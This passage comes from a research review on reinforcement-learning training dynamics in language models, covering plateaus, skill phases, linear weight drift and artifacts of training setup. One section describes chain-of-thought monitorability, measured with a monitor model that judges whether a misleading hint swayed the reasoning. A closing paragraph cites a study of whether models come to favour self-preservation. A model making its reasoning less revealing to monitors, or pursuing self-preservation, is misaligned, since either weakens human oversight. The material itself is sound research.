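When trained on a single length, the model learned lists of 5 but stayed on a nearly flat plateau with lists of 15 or 45. When all three lengths were mixed ($R = 3$), progress on each length carried over to the next. With only 5 and 35 ($R = 7$), reward on the longer lists stayed near zero for the whole run, even though 35 is shorter than 45. This supports the claim about plateaus, but the jump that should follow never came. The theorems also don't determine whether $R = 7$ should produce a plateau, because 3 and 7 are both constants.

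They then trained two language models with GRPO to multiply pairs of $N$-digit numbers. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, with eight rollouts per problem and a reward only for an exact answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three- or four-digit numbers, but scored zero throughout when trained on five-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and improved on lengths from three to nine digits.

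For the mixed runs, they compared closely spaced lengths with widely spaced ones:

| Model | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | every length from 3 to 9 | 3, 6 and 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 | 4, 10 and 18 |

When the gaps between lengths were small, accuracy rose sharply at one length after another, and the hardest length reached non-trivial accuracy. When the gaps were large, accuracy at the middle length had a long plateau, and accuracy at the hardest stayed at zero.

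The comparison is fairest for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. For the larger model, the hardest problems had 10 digits in one mixture and 18 in the other, so the wider gaps aren't the only possible reason for failure. It's also unclear what $R$ should be for multiplication, because going from three digits to six doubles the length of the numbers but quadruples the number of single-digit products.

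In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a more dramatic jump. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in an invented language based on the puzzle game Manufactoria. Each program had to accept strings of colours that contain a given pattern. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress because no rollout earned a reward.

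The researchers first gave programs partial credit for each test case they passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

In a separate experiment, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so it trained without partial credit. Its success rate jumped to about 70 per cent near step 200.

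Sun and colleagues describe the jump in the first task as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The curve alone can't establish that, because a single continuous process can have the same shape. In a toy model with one factor, $J = s$, the success rate takes about 90 times as long to rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent as from 1 to 50 per cent, because every success makes further successes more likely. GRPO scales its updates differently, so the ratio is only a guide. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help by showing any steady growth during the plateau.

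### Difficulty isn't the only gap

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with easier kinds of puzzle. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised matching more general patterns, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds were about equally hard, but the version that practised pattern matching went on to master the target problems almost completely, while the other levelled off at a low success rate. Easier puzzles therefore have to teach something the harder problem uses, which a single difficulty ratio doesn't measure.

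Models fail to learn some hard problems even when they occasionally solve them during training. Chen, He and Zhao looked at problems that a model solved less than 10 per cent of the time before training. For between 17 and 30 per cent of these problems, depending on the model, the run produced correct rollouts but the success rate was still below 10 per cent at the end.

In one experiment, every group of eight rollouts included a correct one, replayed from earlier successes where necessary, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. The model often reached correct answers to the unlearnable problems after incoherent or mistaken reasoning. In longer runs, reward on some of these problems rose sharply while accuracy on separate problems fell. A sudden jump in training reward can therefore be a sign of memorisation rather than a new strategy.

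### How a fairly good strategy can delay a better one

A plateau can also come from competition between strategies. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a solution as two choices. The model first picks a reasoning pattern, such as checking every step or only at the end, and then produces an answer. They assume that each pattern's success rate stays fixed, so training can change only how often the model picks each one.

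In this model, the push on pattern $r$ is its probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the model's overall accuracy:

$$\pi(r)\,\bigl[p_{\text{succ}}(r) - \text{accuracy}\bigr]$$

Training makes patterns with above-average success more common and the others rarer. In the theory's fast case, overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best. Suppose the best pattern succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the second-best 70 per cent and the rest 20 per cent. If the model uses them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, its accuracy is 77 per cent. Only the best pattern is above average, so its probability rises steadily towards 1. Chen, Li and Zou prove that the other patterns' combined probability falls below $\varepsilon$ in a time at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

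In the slow case, called entanglement, the second-best pattern is also above average. Suppose the model starts by picking the best pattern 5 per cent of the time, the second-best 70 per cent and the rest 25 per cent. Its accuracy is then 58.5 per cent. The second-best pattern gets about five times as large a push as the best one because the model uses it more. Accuracy rises towards 70 per cent as the bad patterns disappear, then climbs slowly until the best pattern becomes common enough to take over. The accuracy curve would show an early gain, a plateau and a late improvement in strategy.

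The bound on the length of the slow period depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{probability of all patterns except the second-best}}{\text{probability of the best pattern}}$$

which is 0.30/0.05, or 6, in the example. The bound includes $\gamma$ raised to a power proportional to $\gamma$. Leaving out the constants, $\gamma^\gamma$ is 46,656 when $\gamma$ is 6 but only 27 when it is 3. This is an upper limit, though. It guarantees that the slow period ends by a certain time, not that it lasts that long. The evidence that it can be long comes from the paper's worked example and its training runs.

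In those runs, the model solved long sums, and the patterns differed in how many lines it used. The researchers fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these patterns, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The model reached the best pattern quickly from one starting mixture, but only after a long plateau from another. The starting mixture can therefore create or remove a plateau even when the task and the algorithm stay the same.

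This theory fits a late planning phase better than Huang and colleagues' does, because the delay is in choosing a strategy. But it can't explain an earlier execution phase, since it assumes the model never gets better at carrying out a strategy. In the paper's own experiments, the success rates of individual patterns stayed stable in only some cases. The initial fine-tuning also taught the model the answer format, so these runs left little room for a format phase.

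### Competition between problems

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account from statistical physics in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*. They describe reasoning as a walk through a network. Each node stands for all the partial solutions that lead to the same predictions about what comes next, and each link is a reasoning step. Training strengthens the links on successful routes and weakens the rest.

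In the first stage, the model learns separate routes for separate problems, and reward rises quickly. The second stage begins when these routes start to meet. Routes merge and strengthen each other if their problems need the same next step from a shared node. If the problems need different steps, the more common route tends to prevail, and the model can forget how to solve the other problem. Progress is slower in this stage because a gain on one problem can cause a loss on another.

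Researchers compared a simple non-neural network, a transformer with about 14,000 parameters that solved sliding puzzles, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three, reward rose quickly and then slowly, while solutions first got shorter and then longer. Accuracy on some problems rose and later fell in both the simple network and the language model. The researchers could trace these losses to conflicts at shared nodes only in the simple network, because nobody can list the nodes of a large language model.

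The researchers also tested the boundary by briefly fine-tuning the language model on its own correct solutions, then resuming reinforcement learning. When they did this at the boundary, the final model solved more problems than one trained normally, and its lead grew with the number of attempts, up to the maximum of 64. When they did it at step 400, reward dropped sharply and later recovered only to its earlier level.

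This is better evidence than matching curves, because the same treatment had different effects at different points in training. But two points aren't enough to locate a boundary, and earlier fine-tuning might help more whether or not there is one. Hu and colleagues also chose the first point because reward slowed and responses began to lengthen there. Fine-tuning at several points before and after it would show whether the benefit peaks there. In any case, their two stages don't correspond to execution and planning, since routes for different problems could compete over either.

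Different experiments could test these accounts. Adding problems of intermediate difficulty should shorten a plateau caused by a gap in the training set. Fine-tuning the model to use the best strategy more often should shorten a plateau caused by entanglement. If the slowdown comes from conflicts between problems, training on a smaller set of compatible problems should delay or remove it.

### Boundaries that come from the training setup

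The learning rate is a common cause of boundaries that are unrelated to the order in which a model learns skills. Du and colleagues, for example, saw a plateau end when they restarted training at a constant rate. Many runs use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. If the rate falls to zero, the first half of the run accounts for 82 per cent of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last quarter for only 2.5 per cent. Accuracy would then flatten even if each unit of learning rate improved the model equally.

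Training at a constant learning rate can cause reward to collapse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics problems at a constant rate. Its reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. A cosine schedule that kept the rate at or above 15 per cent of its peak avoided the collapse.

Limits on response length can also create a boundary. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a rule that doubled their limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Suppose the limit cuts off a fifth of responses, and half of those would have been right if they had finished. Raising the limit then adds 10 percentage points of accuracy at once, before the model has learned anything. Average length also jumps, and the number of planning phrases may too, because long solutions can now finish. These jumps are especially easy to mistake for learning because the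 rule raises the limit just when responses are already getting longer.

Data filtering, such as the removal in *DAPO* of groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, changes both the training data and the reward curve. If the curve includes only the remaining groups, its values shift towards 50 per cent. With eight rollouts per problem, a true success rate of 5 per cent appears as 15 per cent, and one of 95 per cent appears as 85 per cent.

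Filtering can also speed up a real shift, because the harder problems that replace mastered ones may depend more on strategy. If 60 per cent of groups are uniform, refilling the batch gives each step 2.5 times as many useful problems. Wang and colleagues added filtering only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because so many of its groups gave no signal. The timing of changes in that run therefore isn't directly comparable with the timing in their other runs.

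Mistakes by the program that checks answers can have similar effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that wrongly rejected some answer formats delayed learning. The model got a useful signal only after it stopped using those formats, so the checker in effect created a format phase. Another checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and training stalled because nearly all rollouts got the same reward.

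### Telling setup changes from learning

The simplest check is to retest saved checkpoints with the same problems, prompt, checker and length limit. If a jump disappears, it came from the measurement. To isolate the effect of a change in the length limit, researchers can test the last checkpoint before the change under both limits. Any difference must come from the limit, because the weights are identical. To check the effect of a learning-rate schedule, they can plot accuracy against the sum of the learning rates used so far instead of the number of steps. A plateau that disappears on that plot probably came from the schedule.

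These checks can't rule out a setup change that alters what the model learns next. For example, a higher length limit may let the model practise strategies that were too long before. To test this, researchers can start several copies of the run from a checkpoint before the suspected boundary, change the setting at different times in different copies, and leave it unchanged in at least one. If the boundary moves with the change, the setting controls its timing. If the boundary appears at about the same step in every copy, including the unchanged one, the setting probably isn't the cause.

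Each version also needs several repeats. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) has a useful design for this. It restarts training from the same checkpoint with the same data order and settings, so that only the random sampling of rollouts differs, and counts how many previously unsolved problems the model learns to solve in each repeat. The spread between repeats shows how far a boundary could move by chance. Changing a setting has to move the boundary further than that for the setting to count as the cause.

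## How regularly the phases appear

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the move from execution to planning as consistent across the eight models they trained, but their notes on individual runs are more mixed. Few other studies have looked for the same order in different models, tasks or sizes.

### Differences between models

The paper's appendix plots the training curves of all eight models. The text around the plots is specific enough to classify seven of them:

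| Model | Execution phase | Planning diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | present | rises steadily |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | present | rises steadily |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | brief or absent | rises at once |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (vision) | brief or absent | rises at once |
| MiMO-VL-Instruct (vision) | brief or absent | rises at once |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | brief or absent | rises at once |
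| Llama-3.1-8B | present | no shift to planning; accuracy stalls, then falls |

The first two rows come from the paper's general description of its Qwen runs, and the other five come from its remarks about each model. Only the two Qwen base models go through both phases in the proposed order. The paper reports no repeated runs, so each row may describe a single seed.

The "brief or absent" finding is also less certain than it sounds. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer it mainly from the planning curve, which rose immediately and together with accuracy. The curve would look the same if a model improved at routine steps and planning simultaneously.

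They offered explanations for these exceptions but didn't test them. One is that strong vision-language models learn the public training sets quickly. Fast learning could explain a short run, but it should shorten both phases, not just the first. Another is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had solid routine skills and mostly needed to adapt to the format before working on strategy. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on routine algebra before the run and seeing whether its execution phase disappears.

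The hypothesis for Llama-3.1-8B is that an intense early focus on correct procedure wiped out the variety of its strategies, leaving it little to explore once routine steps were reliable. But it may have started with few strategies rather than losing them. DeepSeek made the distilled Llama by fine-tuning a Llama-3.1-8B model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model starts on planning at once, but ordinary Llama never does, even though they share an architecture and pretraining. What a model can already do before the run therefore seems to matter more than its architecture.

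The closest thing to a test doesn't support the hypothesis. If lost variety were the problem, HICRA's extra credit for planning phrases should have helped, but on the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B it gave no clear advantage over GRPO, and training became unstable. Wang, Xu and colleagues think the model couldn't reliably carry out its plans. This conflicts with the earlier explanation, in which Llama has mastered routine steps. The two explanations might both be right, since the earlier one is about the base model and this one is about the chat-tuned model, but nobody has measured step accuracy in either model.

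Other statements about Llama also conflict. The main text says that its planning diversity eventually starts to rise, and another passage in the appendix lists Llama-3.1-8B among the models whose accuracy rose steadily. The chat-tuned version's benchmark average also rose from 17.8 per cent before GRPO to 22.5 per cent after it. Some of these conflicts could come from confusing the two versions, or different parts of a run. Until someone repeats the runs, the Llama results are weak evidence for any particular way of failing.

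Later summaries can make the pattern look better established than it is. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents two stages as a general feature of reinforcement learning, with basic capabilities first and reasoning afterwards, but it cites only two studies for the split.

### Straight lines in the weights

The evidence for smooth change covers more training setups. Wang, Liu and colleagues fitted their straight lines to 12 reinforcement learning runs, on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to one supervised run for comparison:

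| What they fitted | Median R², reinforcement learning | Share of fits above 0.7 | Median R², supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | 0.73 to 0.87 | 70 to 82% | 0.43 |
| Log-probabilities of tokens | 0.73 to 0.84 | 61 to 74% | 0.34 |

The supervised run used a different model, easier problems and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the other runs, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the rest.

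The researchers attribute the linearity to noise in the reward. Each solution receives a single verdict, so the pushes on any one token vary widely between rollouts and largely cancel, leaving a slow drift towards whatever most successful solutions have in common. Consistent with this explanation, the median R² of the weights in the supervised run rose from 0.43 to 0.58 when the researchers added noise by randomly reversing the push on some tokens. Too much noise lowered it again. Changing the optimiser or raising the learning rate tenfold left the reinforcement learning runs about as linear as before.

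They also prove that GRPO's average update keeps nearly the same direction, provided the model stays close enough to its starting point. But the size of the update varies with the success rate $p$, in proportion to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This factor grows from 0.5 to 2 as $p$ rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so a model could follow a straight path but move four times as fast later on.

Predicting later training steps is a harder test than fitting past ones. Extending a straight line through a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights at steps 0 and 300 improved accuracy on AIME problems up to a projected step of about 900, after which accuracy declined. Alternating 20 real training steps with 100 projected ones got further. After 180 real steps, this method matched the accuracy that ordinary training reached at step 1,100. Those nine cycles cover 1,080 real and projected steps, so a projected step improved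 accuracy about as much as a real one.

A separate group, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), found something similar in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. For each block of weights, they found the single direction that captured most of the movement. Progress along that direction was almost perfectly linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most blocks.

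That figure is less impressive than it looks, because picking the direction of greatest movement favours smooth curves. A random walk with no drift in a very large number of dimensions traces a quarter of a sine wave along its main direction, and a straight line fits that with an R² of about 0.96. The predictions are better evidence, because extrapolating a random walk would not produce a better model. Wei and colleagues used only the first 15 to 20 per cent of each run to predict the final models, and their predicted models scored 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4 per cent on the MATH problem set. The fully trained models scored 71.5, 85.5 and 88.5 per cent.

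*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported linear movement along one main direction and used it to speed up training by up to 2.5 times. But *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that not all parameters behave this way. Lines fitted to the first ten checkpoints of a run did not accurately predict the changes over the next five. Wang, Liu and colleagues also saw linearity break down near entropy collapse, when a model's output becomes almost deterministic.

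These studies provide less evidence about the early phases than about the rest of a run. Most of the models that Wang, Liu and colleagues used could already write long, well-formatted solutions, so they had little left to learn about format or routine work. In the solutions they tracked, words such as "wait" and "therefore" shifted a lot while many calculations barely changed, as we'd expect from a model with no execution phase. For extrapolation, they advise starting the line 20 to 30 per cent of the way through a run, after an unstable initial period. The best counterexample is a run that started directly from the Qwen3-8B base model. It had plenty of early learning to do, and its weights had the highest median R² of all, at 0.87.

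### How steady movement can produce phases

Training can go through distinct phases even when the weights change smoothly, because a token's probability isn't proportional to the score the model gives it. As the score rises, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then a lot, then little again.

Suppose the score for using the answer tag starts at −2, the score for choosing a good strategy starts at −6, and both rise by 1 every 100 steps. The probability of each behaviour is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Suppose also that a response is correct 30 per cent of the time with a poor strategy and 70 per cent with a good one, and that it earns reward only if it uses the tag.

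| Step | Uses the tag | Good strategy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| 400 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 30.6% |
| 600 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 69.3% |

Over the first 400 steps, strict accuracy rises by 27 points, and better formatting alone would have produced 23 of them. Over the next 400, it rises by 34 points, and better strategy alone would have produced 27. This is a format phase followed by a planning phase, although nothing in the model began improving faster or slower. The order comes entirely from the starting scores. The accuracy column shows no obvious boundary between the phases, so someone plotting only accuracy would miss them.

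A linearity test wouldn't reveal the phases. Across the six steps in the table, the log-probability of a good strategy fits a straight line with an R² of 0.91. The R² for the tag is 0.66, which is no lower than for many tokens in the real runs.

Wei and colleagues provide a real example of the bend. In one experiment, they used the first 75 steps of a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to predict its weights at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Their method spaces these predicted models evenly along a straight line. The base model scored 48.2 per cent on MATH, and the five predicted models scored 67.8, 70.0, 70.1, 70.9 and 71.6. The first predicted model had already made about 84 per cent of the total gain. Much of that gain probably came from formatting, since rewarding format alone gives this model most of its usual improvement.

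Smooth change inside the model counts against a stronger version of the phase account, in which the algorithm finishes one kind of learning before starting another.

### Thirteen checkpoints of OLMo-2

The error-detecting probes that Bangera and Gupta trained are evidence of a more specific kind of stability. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen flawed solution a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

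Those scores are for an error that added 3 to a number. Their spread of 0.042 is smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement, about 0.044 either way. Two other errors, swapping an operation and rescaling a result, gave spreads of 0.032 and 0.033.

The probes would have missed some kinds of improvement. When the researchers repeated the test at every layer of the network, the average AUROC at the sixth layer was 0.983, which leaves almost no room to rise. The test also used grade-school arithmetic errors that were easy to spot, so a model might learn to notice subtler mistakes without affecting these scores.

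The run also didn't improve the model much. First-try accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 128. Such a small improvement makes phases hard to detect in this run. The result fits the view that later training mostly makes existing abilities more dependable, but only for one small model on one kind of problem.

### Early and late gains in monitorability

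Some properties that nobody rewards, such as monitorability, also change unevenly over a run. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) define monitorability as the degree to which a model's written reasoning faithfully and informatively reflects its internal computation. It matters for catching unsafe behaviour by reading that reasoning.

To measure it, they mostly add a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. Another language model, the monitor, then reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

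$$\text{TPR} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}} \times \text{TNR}_{\text{hint not followed}}}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hint-following responses that the monitor flags, adjusted for responses that would have given the same wrong answer without the hint. The true negative rates (TNRs) are the shares of other responses that the monitor does not flag.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of responses choose B without the hint and 50 per cent do with it. The hint accounts for 80 per cent of the B answers given with it. If the monitor flags 40 per cent of those answers, the adjusted rate is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If it also correctly clears 95 per cent of responses without a hint and 90 per cent of responses that had a hint but didn't follow it, the score is 0.5 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or 0.46.

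Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on different kinds of problem. Averaged over the two models, the gains were:

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
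| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain was larger in every row, even though the later period was longer. For Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics, the late change was −0.05.

The way the gains were measured exaggerates the contrast between early and late gains. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is measured from that early peak. If the early period had three checkpoints, each with a random error of about 0.03, a model that never changed would still show an average early gain of about 0.025, and its late gain would be measured from that inflated peak. An error of this size is too small to explain the gains of 0.11 and above, but it could account for a good part of the 0.06 gain in science.

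The early gains might come from the same sharpening that makes execution tokens more predictable. Checkpoints with lower token entropy tended to have higher monitorability, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions, though this doesn't show that one causes the other.

The timing of the late plateau depends partly on the training data. When the researchers trained first on everything except instruction following and then on instruction following, for 600 steps each, peak monitorability rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. All of this evidence comes from one research group and two Qwen-derived models, and it concerns how revealing the reasoning is, not which skill improves.

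### Code, tools and search

Outside mathematics, researchers usually track rewards and tool calls, so there is little evidence about the order of the phases. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on several domains at once. Its overall reward rose steadily and its mathematics reward improved consistently, while its code reward fluctuated. Responses grew longer and then levelled off. None of these curves distinguishes between format, execution and planning.

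Whether to call a tool is one of the main strategic choices for a model that has them, and accuracy can rise whether or not the model keeps calling them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two methods. Both improved training accuracy, but the model kept using tools under one and increasingly answered without them under the other. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per problem. With an earlier stage that rewarded tool use directly, it made about three to five, even though the second stage had no such bonus. A correctness reward therefore doesn't reliably produce a late growth in strategy.

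*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on planning outside mathematics. Its tasks cover web search, data analysis, mathematics and science. The models write explicit plans with proposed actions and predicted results, so planned steps can be counted without searching for phrases. In a 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning lengthened the average plan by 22.8 per cent, with the largest increase in science (32.7 per cent) and the smallest in web tasks (20.9 per cent). The share of turns with a plan rose by only about two percentage points, but the share with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent.

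Looking further ahead is a more convincing sign of better planning than a wider mix of phrases, because it changes the plan itself. But the model had learned to write such plans from supervised examples before the run. The comparison also covers only the start and end of the run, so it can't show whether planning improved late.

Deng, Hou and colleagues tracked a smaller pair of runs, measuring them every 100 steps. Both started from Qwen3-8B, but one version had first learned to plan from supervised examples. Its accuracy rose steadily to 56.2 per cent at step 400. The other version's accuracy peaked at step 200 and then fell to 47.6 per cent at step 400, while its responses kept getting longer and more of them exceeded the length limit. As with the two Llamas, the same underlying model can develop very differently depending on what it learned beforehand.

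### Repeated runs and larger models

Final accuracy is fairly repeatable across seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to build machine-learning systems with tools, and three seeds of the ordinary outcome-reward run ended at 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three seeds for each. By step 6,000, the standard deviation in accuracy was roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller model and below 0.5 for the larger.

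That study also tracked why programs failed, which is closer to the evidence needed to show phases. The 32-billion-parameter model exceeded time or memory limits in 17.3 per cent of cases when the researchers filtered the training tests most strictly, compared with 8.7 per cent when they kept all the tests, but strict filtering reduced wrong answers. The pattern held across seeds and at both model sizes, so the mix of errors that training removes can be reproducible, although the choice of tests determined that mix here.

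Other behaviour is much less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depended on its written reasoning. Three runs with the same accuracy reward but different seeds gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the sign changed. The spread between seeds was larger than the difference between the two rewards the study compared. Because claims about phases concern behaviour rather than final accuracy, single runs are especially risky evidence for them.

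Another gap is that no study has followed format, execution and planning through a run on a model as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The linear-dynamics runs stop at 32 billion parameters, and Wang, Liu and colleagues leave models above 100 billion to future work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was far larger, but DeepSeek published word counts and accuracy for it, not separate measures of the three.

Researchers could already run a better test on smaller models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studied whether OLMo-3-7B-Think came to favour goals such as self-preservation, using the versions from before reinforcement learning and 13 intermediate checkpoints from step 50 to step 1,375. Researchers could give the same checkpoints a fixed set of mathematics problems and measure tag rate, single-step accuracy and choice of strategy on each. This would not show changes within the first 50 steps,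 and the checkpoints come from a single run of a model that had already learned to write long solutions.
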